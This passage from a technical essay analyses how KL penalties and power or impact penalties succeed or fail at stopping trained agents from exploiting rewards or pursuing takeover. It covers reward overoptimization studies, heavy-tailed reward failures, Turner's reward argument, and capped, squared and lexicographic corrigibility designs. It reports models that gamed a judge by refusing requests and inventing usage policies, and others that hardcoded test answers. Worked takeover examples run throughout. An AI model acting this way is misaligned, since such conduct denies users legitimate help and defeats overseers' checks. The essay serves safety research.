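0.6 × ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99) ≈ 2.1 nats

For any β above zero, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. In the example this gives:

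| β | Share of flattering answers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | 4.61 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so if the reward for flattery is ten times larger, β must be ten times larger to have the same effect. A reference model that rarely flatters helps surprisingly little. If it flatters once in a hundred answers, flattery becomes the more common answer once β falls below 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. If it flatters once in a million, the threshold is about 0.07, so making flattery ten thousand times rarer lets developers reduce β only by a factor of three.

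### Overoptimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they trained language models to score highly on a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

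The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which means that the decline set in later and the model reached a higher peak.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier, much as stopping the training run would. For the same drift, the penalty also raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers therefore set the coefficient to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings, and their algorithm already limits how much the model changes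 in each update.

A well-chosen coefficient could therefore have kept the model from going past the peak, but finding it requires the gold score, which real developers don't have. Improving the proxy, by contrast, moved the peak.

Using a more capable model did not worsen the problem in this experiment. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same drift as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was similar for both. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advised caution about extending the curves to stronger systems.

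*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. When the proxy judge gave its score without reasoning first, the gold score again fell as training went on.

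When the proxy judge did reason, the trained models scored well even with the gold judge, but they cheated by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. Liu and colleagues had left out the KL penalty because it hadn't improved their results, so the experiment didn't test whether a penalty would have prevented the cheating. It still shows that a trained model can cheat on the measure researchers use to check it, which is also a risk for anyone who tests a power penalty against a second measure of power.

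### Unlimited reward for almost no drift

A KL penalty can fail at every coefficient if the reward's errors are extreme enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true usefulness and an error, and studied heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ probability of giving an answer with an error worth t points, and training raises this probability to 10/t. The average reward then rises by about 10 points, whatever t is. The last column shows the break-even value of β, which is this gain divided by the drift.

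| Error in points (t) | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | KL (nats) | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 507 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 35,000 |

The model earns its 10 points from ever rarer and more extreme answers, and the penalty shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the model behaves like the reference model 99,999 times out of 100,000, so it is hardly more useful than before.

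Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. Their result covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. The proof shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and the researchers think it more likely that reward and drift would both grow.

The penalty works when usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit. The best policy then becomes more and more useful as β falls towards zero. (The proof also assumes that rewards vary continuously.) Relaxing the penalty is an improvement in this case, because the model gains usefulness along with error.

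Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both seemed to be light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best of these in 1 per cent of its answers would drift by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. But light tails alone don't explain why Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors weren't independent of usefulness, so that the answers it overrated tended to be worse.

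A cap on the reward rules out the heavy-tail failure but can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

### A reference model that only imitates people

The KL penalty also relies on the reference model being safe. That model has usually been trained to predict what people write, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this makes it a poor safeguard against a very capable agent.

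They analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave as they always have. Another is that they will behave this way until some new event occurs and then maximize reward. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it has at least about a millionth of the first one's weight, and past behaviour can't rule it out because the event has never happened. Once it happens, an agent can switch to maximizing reward with a drift of at most about 14 nats, even if no person would do so.

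The bound doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime. If the switch earns an extra 0.5 points per step, the break-even β is about 36 over 1,000 steps and 360 over 10,000 steps. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as the reference. The agent played a teacher and earned up to 1 point whenever a simulated student replied in a positive tone. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) but couldn't find a workable coefficient. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the penalty was "swamped and ignored". With a penalty high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned to earn much reward.

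They then limited the total drift per conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student replied with silence, which the scoring program rated as neutral and worth 0.5 points. Most of the drift came from the first few empty messages, and later ones added little. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model to this agent in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent.

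In the experiment, an agent turned an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. This supports part of the theory, but it doesn't show that the best strategies are always simple. The ideal imitator is also very different from any real language model.

### How developers set the coefficient now

Since 2025, many developers have lowered the coefficient or dropped the penalty, especially for tasks where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for long reasoning, removes the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no reward model to exploit. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also mainly uses rule-based rewards and β = 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that different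 subjects need different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics.

Others keep the penalty because training can break down without it. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers trillion-parameter training, removing the penalty made the reward crash, while runs with it remained stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that even a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented collapse. But 0.001 wasn't enough in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), where the reward fell to zero around step 900. The researchers say this happened because the penalty limits average drift but doesn't stop individual updates from being too large. They tested no other value in that setting.

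These coefficients are small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value, and *Euston* (2026) uses 0.001, which its developers describe as low enough to give the model substantial freedom. In the two-outcome formula, a 1-point advantage at β = 0.001 multiplies an answer's odds by e^1000. A fully trained model would give the higher-scoring answer unless the reference model almost never gave it. Real training stops well before that point, so a coefficient this small probably does more to keep training steady than to outweigh the reward for bad answers.

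A fixed penalty may be too small to prevent the model from exploiting its reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while performance on separate test questions falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 and stopping training earlier. However, in the experiments reported in *ARMOR* (2026), a penalty strong enough to keep training stable also prevented the model from improving.

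A small coefficient can be enough with a different penalty. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested its own KL-based penalty at weights from 0.01 to 1. Strict reward hacking fell from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.7 per cent at every weight, although some remained with one prompt. Higher weights mainly reduced accuracy.

A penalty's strength is also hard to judge from its coefficient alone. Training programs estimate KL from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that performance at β = 0.1 depended on which estimator the program used and whether the estimate went into the reward, the loss function or both.

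Some developers move the reference model instead of lowering β. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically resetting the reference to the current model worked better than gradually lowering β, although both lead to the same best policy in theory. The researchers think the resets keep the model near answers that the reward model judges accurately. *What Broke & Why* warns that each reset weakens the tie to the original model.

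### What carries over to power penalties

Larger rewards weaken either penalty unless the measured quantity grows too. Cohen's failed search for a coefficient is a real example of a safe window that appears to be empty. Gao's results suggest that a better measure may help more than a different coefficient.

The heavy-tail theorem applies only partly to power penalties. It relies on a tiny change in the probability of a rare answer causing very little drift, whereas a penalty based on expected attainable value changes in proportion to the probability. If a gamble has a 1 per cent chance of bringing both a large reward and a large gain in power, its expected reward and its penalty before multiplying by λ are each 1 per cent of what they would be if success were certain. Their ratio stays the same, so lowering the chance of success doesn't make the gamble more attractive.

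The reasons for dropping the KL penalty don't apply to power penalties. A model may have to write very differently to solve harder mathematics, but it doesn't need more passwords or servers for that. The main practical reason for keeping the KL penalty is that training may collapse without it, which gives developers a commercial motive to keep it. There is no comparable evidence that removing a power penalty would harm training, so developers might drop it more easily.

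### Whether a trained agent weighs the penalty

The calculations so far treat the agent as comparing reward with penalty before it acts. Turner disputes this for common training methods in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza would be one if it preferred the reward signal to eating the pizza. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default. In his view, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network, so it shapes the network's habits without necessarily becoming its goal.

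Suppose an agent can finish a task directly for 1 point, or collect extra passwords first and earn 1.2 points. Collecting the passwords carries a power penalty of 0.5, which is multiplied by λ. At λ = 1 the second method scores 0.7, so training makes it less common. After deployment, the agent finds passwords that would be worth 100 points. An agent that weighs reward against penalty would collect them, because 100 is far more than 0.5. On Turner's account, nobody is calculating a reward any more, and the agent may simply have a habit of leaving passwords alone. Whether it leaves these alone depends on how that habit generalizes.

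If Turner is right, a larger reward in the outside world doesn't automatically override the effect of a penalty used in training, but a higher λ doesn't guarantee safety either. If the agent never attempts a takeover during training, it is never penalized for one, whatever λ is, so its restraint has to come from what it learned in milder cases.

The theory of KL penalties fits this account fairly well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a starting belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes training as matching a target distribution. In both descriptions, β helps determine the target behaviour, and the finished model need not represent β itself.

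In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly from rewards without using a model of the world to plan. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A system that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the highest predicted reward weighs reward when it acts. Some critics expect any highly capable agent to plan this way at least some of the time. Cohen and colleagues expect sufficiently capable learners to recognize that they could gain by taking control of their own reward.

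Evidence that language models exploit reward errors doesn't settle the dispute. Turner replies that a model that writes a test's expected answers directly into its program has found an unintended solution, without necessarily caring about reward for its own sake. The exploit may be just as harmful either way, but comparing the model's reward with λ times its penalty can predict its next choice only if the model does care about reward.

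That prediction is most reliable when the system computes the penalty while choosing an action, as Calibrated Collective Oversight does. Raising λ can then change the next choice without retraining. When developers use λ only during training, they have to test the finished agent to find out how much restraint it has learned.

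## Replacing the constant price

With a constant λ, the penalty per unit of power stays the same no matter how much reward that power brings. Designers who expect rewards to grow can change the formula instead of looking for a larger λ. They can cap the reward, make the penalty grow faster than the change in power, or give low impact priority over the task.

### A capped reward and an uncapped penalty

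Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a cap three years before AUP. Their agent maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is the task utility, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ has the role of λ. They want u to have a maximum that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, while R has no upper limit. The agent then can't offset an ever larger impact with an ever larger reward.

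R measures power indirectly. One version compares the world with one in which nobody switched the AI on, using millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

In the three-plan example, a cap of 1 undoes the tenfold rise in the takeover's reward. Designers could also set the cap lower.

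| Cap | Useful task | Larger task | Takeover | Safe window | Best plan as λ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10 | None | Takeover |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.4 | Takeover |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.035 to 0.4 | Larger task |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 to 0.4 | Useful task |

At a cap of 0.7, the takeover can't beat the larger task at any λ above zero, because both earn the same reward and the takeover has a higher penalty. A cap of 0.4 widens the window further, but the agent then has no reason to do the larger task. The cap sacrifices useful work whenever people would value a better result than the cap rewards.

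### Paying for certainty

A capped agent may still want power if it makes reaching the cap more likely. Suppose ordinary work earns the full reward of 1 with probability p, at almost no penalty. Certainty is then worth at most 1 − p more, so the agent will accept a total penalty (before λ) of at most

(1 − p)/λ

At p = 0.99 and λ = 0.001, the agent will accept up to 10 units, fewer than the 20 a takeover requires. But if someone threatens to switch the agent off and p falls to 0.95, it will accept up to 50. A takeover that guarantees success now adds 0.05 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.02.

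Armstrong and Levinstein don't discuss this incentive. Designers could rely on such a low λ only if their condition that the maximum be easy to reach held in every situation. Otherwise designers need λ = 0.05, which deters the takeover even if ordinary work has no chance of success.

### Why tuning μ may not be enough

Armstrong and Levinstein considered lowering μ step by step, much as Turner later proposed, but they didn't think this was especially safe, because a single step could skip over the safe range.

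They were more worried that there might be no safe range. If people can see that the AI has done something, news of it could affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. Even the smallest useful act might then have a large R.

Their remedy is to exempt the effect people want. For example, R could ignore the content of a message from the AI but count everything else the AI changes. In the three-plan example, an exemption that reduces the useful task's penalty from 1 to 0.1 raises its break-even coefficient from 0.4 to 4. At λ = 1, the agent would then do the task and not attempt the takeover, even if the takeover earned 10. However, the exempted message could itself be dangerous.

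In another of their designs, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and cares only about what would happen if the other AI were off. In that case the laser would miss, so supplying the correct coordinate has little impact. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. This works only while neither AI can tell that the other is on.

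### Penalties that rise faster than power

Designers can also penalize large power changes disproportionately without changing the reward. The next table shows two such penalties applied to the three plans, again with a takeover reward of 10. P is a plan's total penalty before λ is applied.

| Penalty | Useful task (P = 1) | Larger task (P = 2) | Takeover (P = 20) | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
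| λP | λ | 2λ | 20λ | None |
| λP² | λ | 4λ | 400λ | 0.025 to 0.4 |
| λ(e^P − 1) | 1.7λ | 6.4λ | about 485 million λ | 0.00000002 to 0.23 |

With the exponential penalty, the takeover's reward could exceed 100 million before the window closed. But this protection depends on the unit. If the unit were 100 times larger, the values of P would be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2, and the penalty on the takeover would be only 22 times the penalty on the useful task. The takeover earns 25 times as much as the useful task, so no window would remain. Squaring P keeps the ratio of penalties at 400 in any unit, although λ has to change with the square of the unit.

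The penalty also depends on whether the formula applies to each step or to the total. If the agent splits the takeover into 20 steps with a penalty of 1 each, the squares add up to 20 instead of 400. With 200 steps of 0.1, they add up to 2. Designers can prevent this by squaring a running total, but then each useful task adds more to the square than the one before. The first adds 1, the second 3 and the third 5. At λ = 0.1, an agent that earns 0.4 per task stops after two. Resetting the total every week would let it resume work, but would also let it spread a takeover over several weeks.

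### Tests of logarithms, exponentials and squares

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested curved formulas on side effects rather than power. Their agents learn separate Q-values for the task and for a safety goal, transform both, and add the results. The most successful transform, SFELLA, is

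f(x) = ln(1 + x) when x is above zero, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A value of 10 becomes 2.4, while −10 becomes about −22,000. The agent therefore gains less and less from extra reward and gives increasing weight to larger harms. Another method, SEBA, squares the safety penalty and leaves the task value unchanged.

The researchers compared these with a plain sum and with a threshold method, which brings the safety goal up to a set level before pursuing the task. They used four small grid worlds. In two, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop some, but dropped bottles break in only one of these worlds. The third has a crate that the agent can push into a corner, and the fourth has doors that the agent should close behind it.

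The table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes, with task values multiplied by 0.01, 1 and 100. The scores combine task success and safety, and higher is better.

| Method | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles | Crate | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6.0 / 1.5 / 1.4 | 27.3 / 28.8 / 28.7 | 10.8 / −15.0 / −15.0 | 4.1 / −0.5 / −0.6 |
| SEBA | 6.3 / 1.4 / 1.5 | 27.7 / 28.7 / 28.8 | 10.9 / −15.0 / −15.0 | 3.4 / −0.5 / −0.5 |
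| SFELLA | 5.5 / 6.5 / 6.4 | 26.8 / 28.0 / 27.9 | 10.9 / −10.3 / −11.0 | 3.7 / 4.4 / 4.2 |
| Threshold | 2.0 / 1.8 / 1.8 | 27.0 / 27.1 / 27.1 | 10.8 / 10.8 / 10.8 | 4.1 / 3.9 / 3.9 |

With a constant coefficient, the plain sum works well when task values are small, but its score drops sharply in three worlds as those values grow. SFELLA avoids this drop in two of the three worlds, and the threshold method avoids it in all three. Squaring the penalties didn't help, perhaps because many were below 1 and squaring made them smaller.

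These differences mostly reflect mistakes during learning. After training, the best new method and the threshold method performed almost equally well. SFELLA's advantage in the breakable-bottles world also disappeared when the researchers transformed rewards instead of Q-values. Smith and colleagues' earlier paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, reported a good score of 11.1 for SFELLA in the crate world, but the later paper reported −10.3.

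The earlier paper also has some evidence that a cap can hurt performance. It tested an agent that applied the formula 1 − e^(−x) to all values, so that no task value could count for more than 1. When task values became 100 times larger, this agent's score in the unbreakable-bottles world fell from 18.1 to 1.9, while SFELLA's stayed at about 27. The two formulas differ only for positive values, so the likely cause is that the capped formula is almost flat at high values, where a better result counts for barely more than a good one.

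Someone still has to set the scale of the inputs, because SFELLA suits values between about −3 and 3. Its score with breakable bottles fell from 6.5 to −3.5 when Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety values by 100, and to 1.4 when they divided them by 100.

### Ranking five goals by weight

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts safety above the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

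| Weight | Score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Deference | Waiting for human approval before acting |
| w₂ | Access to the off-switch | Leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged |
| w₃ | Truthfulness | Making only true statements |
| w₄ | Low impact | Leaving a set of auxiliary scores unchanged |
| w₅ | Task | Doing the job, for a reward between −B and B |

The low-impact score adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe everything. It averages the absolute changes in the agent's expected auxiliary scores, so the penalty lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the original AUP, it uses scores of the resulting situation rather than attainable values, so it detects power only if designers choose auxiliary scores that reflect power.

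The weights must decrease from w₁ to w₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B × w₅

w₄ > (2B/m) × w₅

Here m is a constant between 0 and 1 that works as the smallest non-zero impact penalty. The task rewards of two actions can differ by at most 2B, so the last condition makes even the smallest penalty outweigh any possible gain in task reward. This condition is Overman and Bayati's bound B/κ again, with w₄/w₅ in place of λ.

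The next table shows how large the weights must be if w₅ is 1. Each is the smallest whole number that fits.

| B | m | w₄ | w₃ | w₂ | w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 201 | 202 | 203 | 313 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2,001 | 2,002 | 2,003 | 3,004 |

If the range of rewards grows tenfold, the penalty per unit of impact must grow tenfold too, so the ranking is reliable only if the cap B holds.

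It also leaves little room for useful work. Dividing the penalties in the three-plan example by 20, so that they fit between 0 and 1, gives 0.05, 0.1 and 1. With m = 0.05 and B = 1, w₄ must be more than 40 times w₅. The useful task then earns 0.4 but incurs a penalty of at least 2, so the agent does nothing. Designers could set m = 1 so that only the takeover counts, but then w₄/w₅ would be an ordinary λ that they have to place within the safe window.

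Nayebi's 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests two ways to handle very small penalties. One rounds every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step, so even trivial effects incur a substantial penalty. The other ignores impacts below a margin, but an agent could still exceed that margin slightly because the penalty for a tiny excess is close to zero.

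### What Nayebi's theorems assume

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision with exact scores, the best policy always waits for approval, preserves the off-switch, tells the truth and has no measured impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The proof doesn't require people to judge perfectly, but a separate guarantee that people benefit requires them to shut the agent down whenever acting would be worse than shutdown.

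Another theorem allows for errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. Suppose B = 1, m = 0.1 and the weights are 2,000, 1,002, 1,001, 1,000 and 1. If each score can be off by 0.001 and the agent plans perfectly, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 24 per cent on the chance of failure. Making the first four weights ten times larger barely changes this bound, because it magnifies the errors along with the safety margins.

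For agents that make many decisions, the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with w₅ multiplied by B). But the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that sum, so the requirement can hold only if the agent values a reward one step away less than 1/11 as much as an immediate one (γ < 1/11). Enlarging the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, wouldn't satisfy the requirement, because the sum grows too. In the workshop version, Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-to-use solution for current language models.

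### Priority without weights

A strict ranking needs no weights. The agent compares plans by impact and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for such a ranking for shutdown instructions. They argue that obeying such an instruction must be infinitely more valuable than any task, so that no finite reward can outweigh it.

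*LexiSafe* (2026) reports practical advantages from ranking goals during training. The agent met the limit on whichever problem the researchers ranked as more serious, crashes or speeding, before improving anything else. A comparison method with crash weights from 10 to 5,000 needed careful tuning for each task.

With a power penalty, exact ties would be rare, so under a strict ranking the agent would choose a useless plan with a penalty of 0.001 over an excellent one with 0.002. Designers therefore need a tolerance, below which all penalties count as equal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier methods that likewise permit a specified loss in a higher-ranked goal. In the three-plan example, a tolerance of 2.5 allows both useful tasks and excludes the takeover, however large its reward. But the tolerance is a fixed limit on impact, and the agent can use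 all of it whenever that earns even slightly more reward. If the takeover's measured penalty fell to 2.2, it would be within the tolerance, and the agent would choose it for its higher reward.

### What designers still set by hand

The next table compares the designs in the three-plan example. In each case, only the takeover's reward or its measured penalty changes.

| Design | Takeover's reward rises from 1 to 10 | Takeover's penalty falls from 20 to 2.2 | What designers must set |
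|---|---|---|---|
| Reward capped at 1 | Window stays at 0.05 to 0.4 | No window | The cap and λ |
| Squared total penalty | Window of 0.025 to 0.4 | Window of 0.21 to 0.4 | λ, the unit and when the total resets |
| Nayebi's weights, with m = 0.05 | Takeover and useful tasks both excluded | Takeover and useful tasks both excluded | B, m, the weights and the auxiliary scores |
| Strict ranking, with a tolerance of 2.5 | Takeover excluded | Takeover allowed | The ranking and the tolerance |

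Designers could combine a cap with a squared penalty, since the two address different problems. But if the takeover's measured penalty is zero, squaring leaves it at zero, and the takeover counts as harmless under a strict ranking. In Nayebi's framework, the agent would still have to ask for approval, so the outcome would depend on whether people recognized the plan as a takeover.
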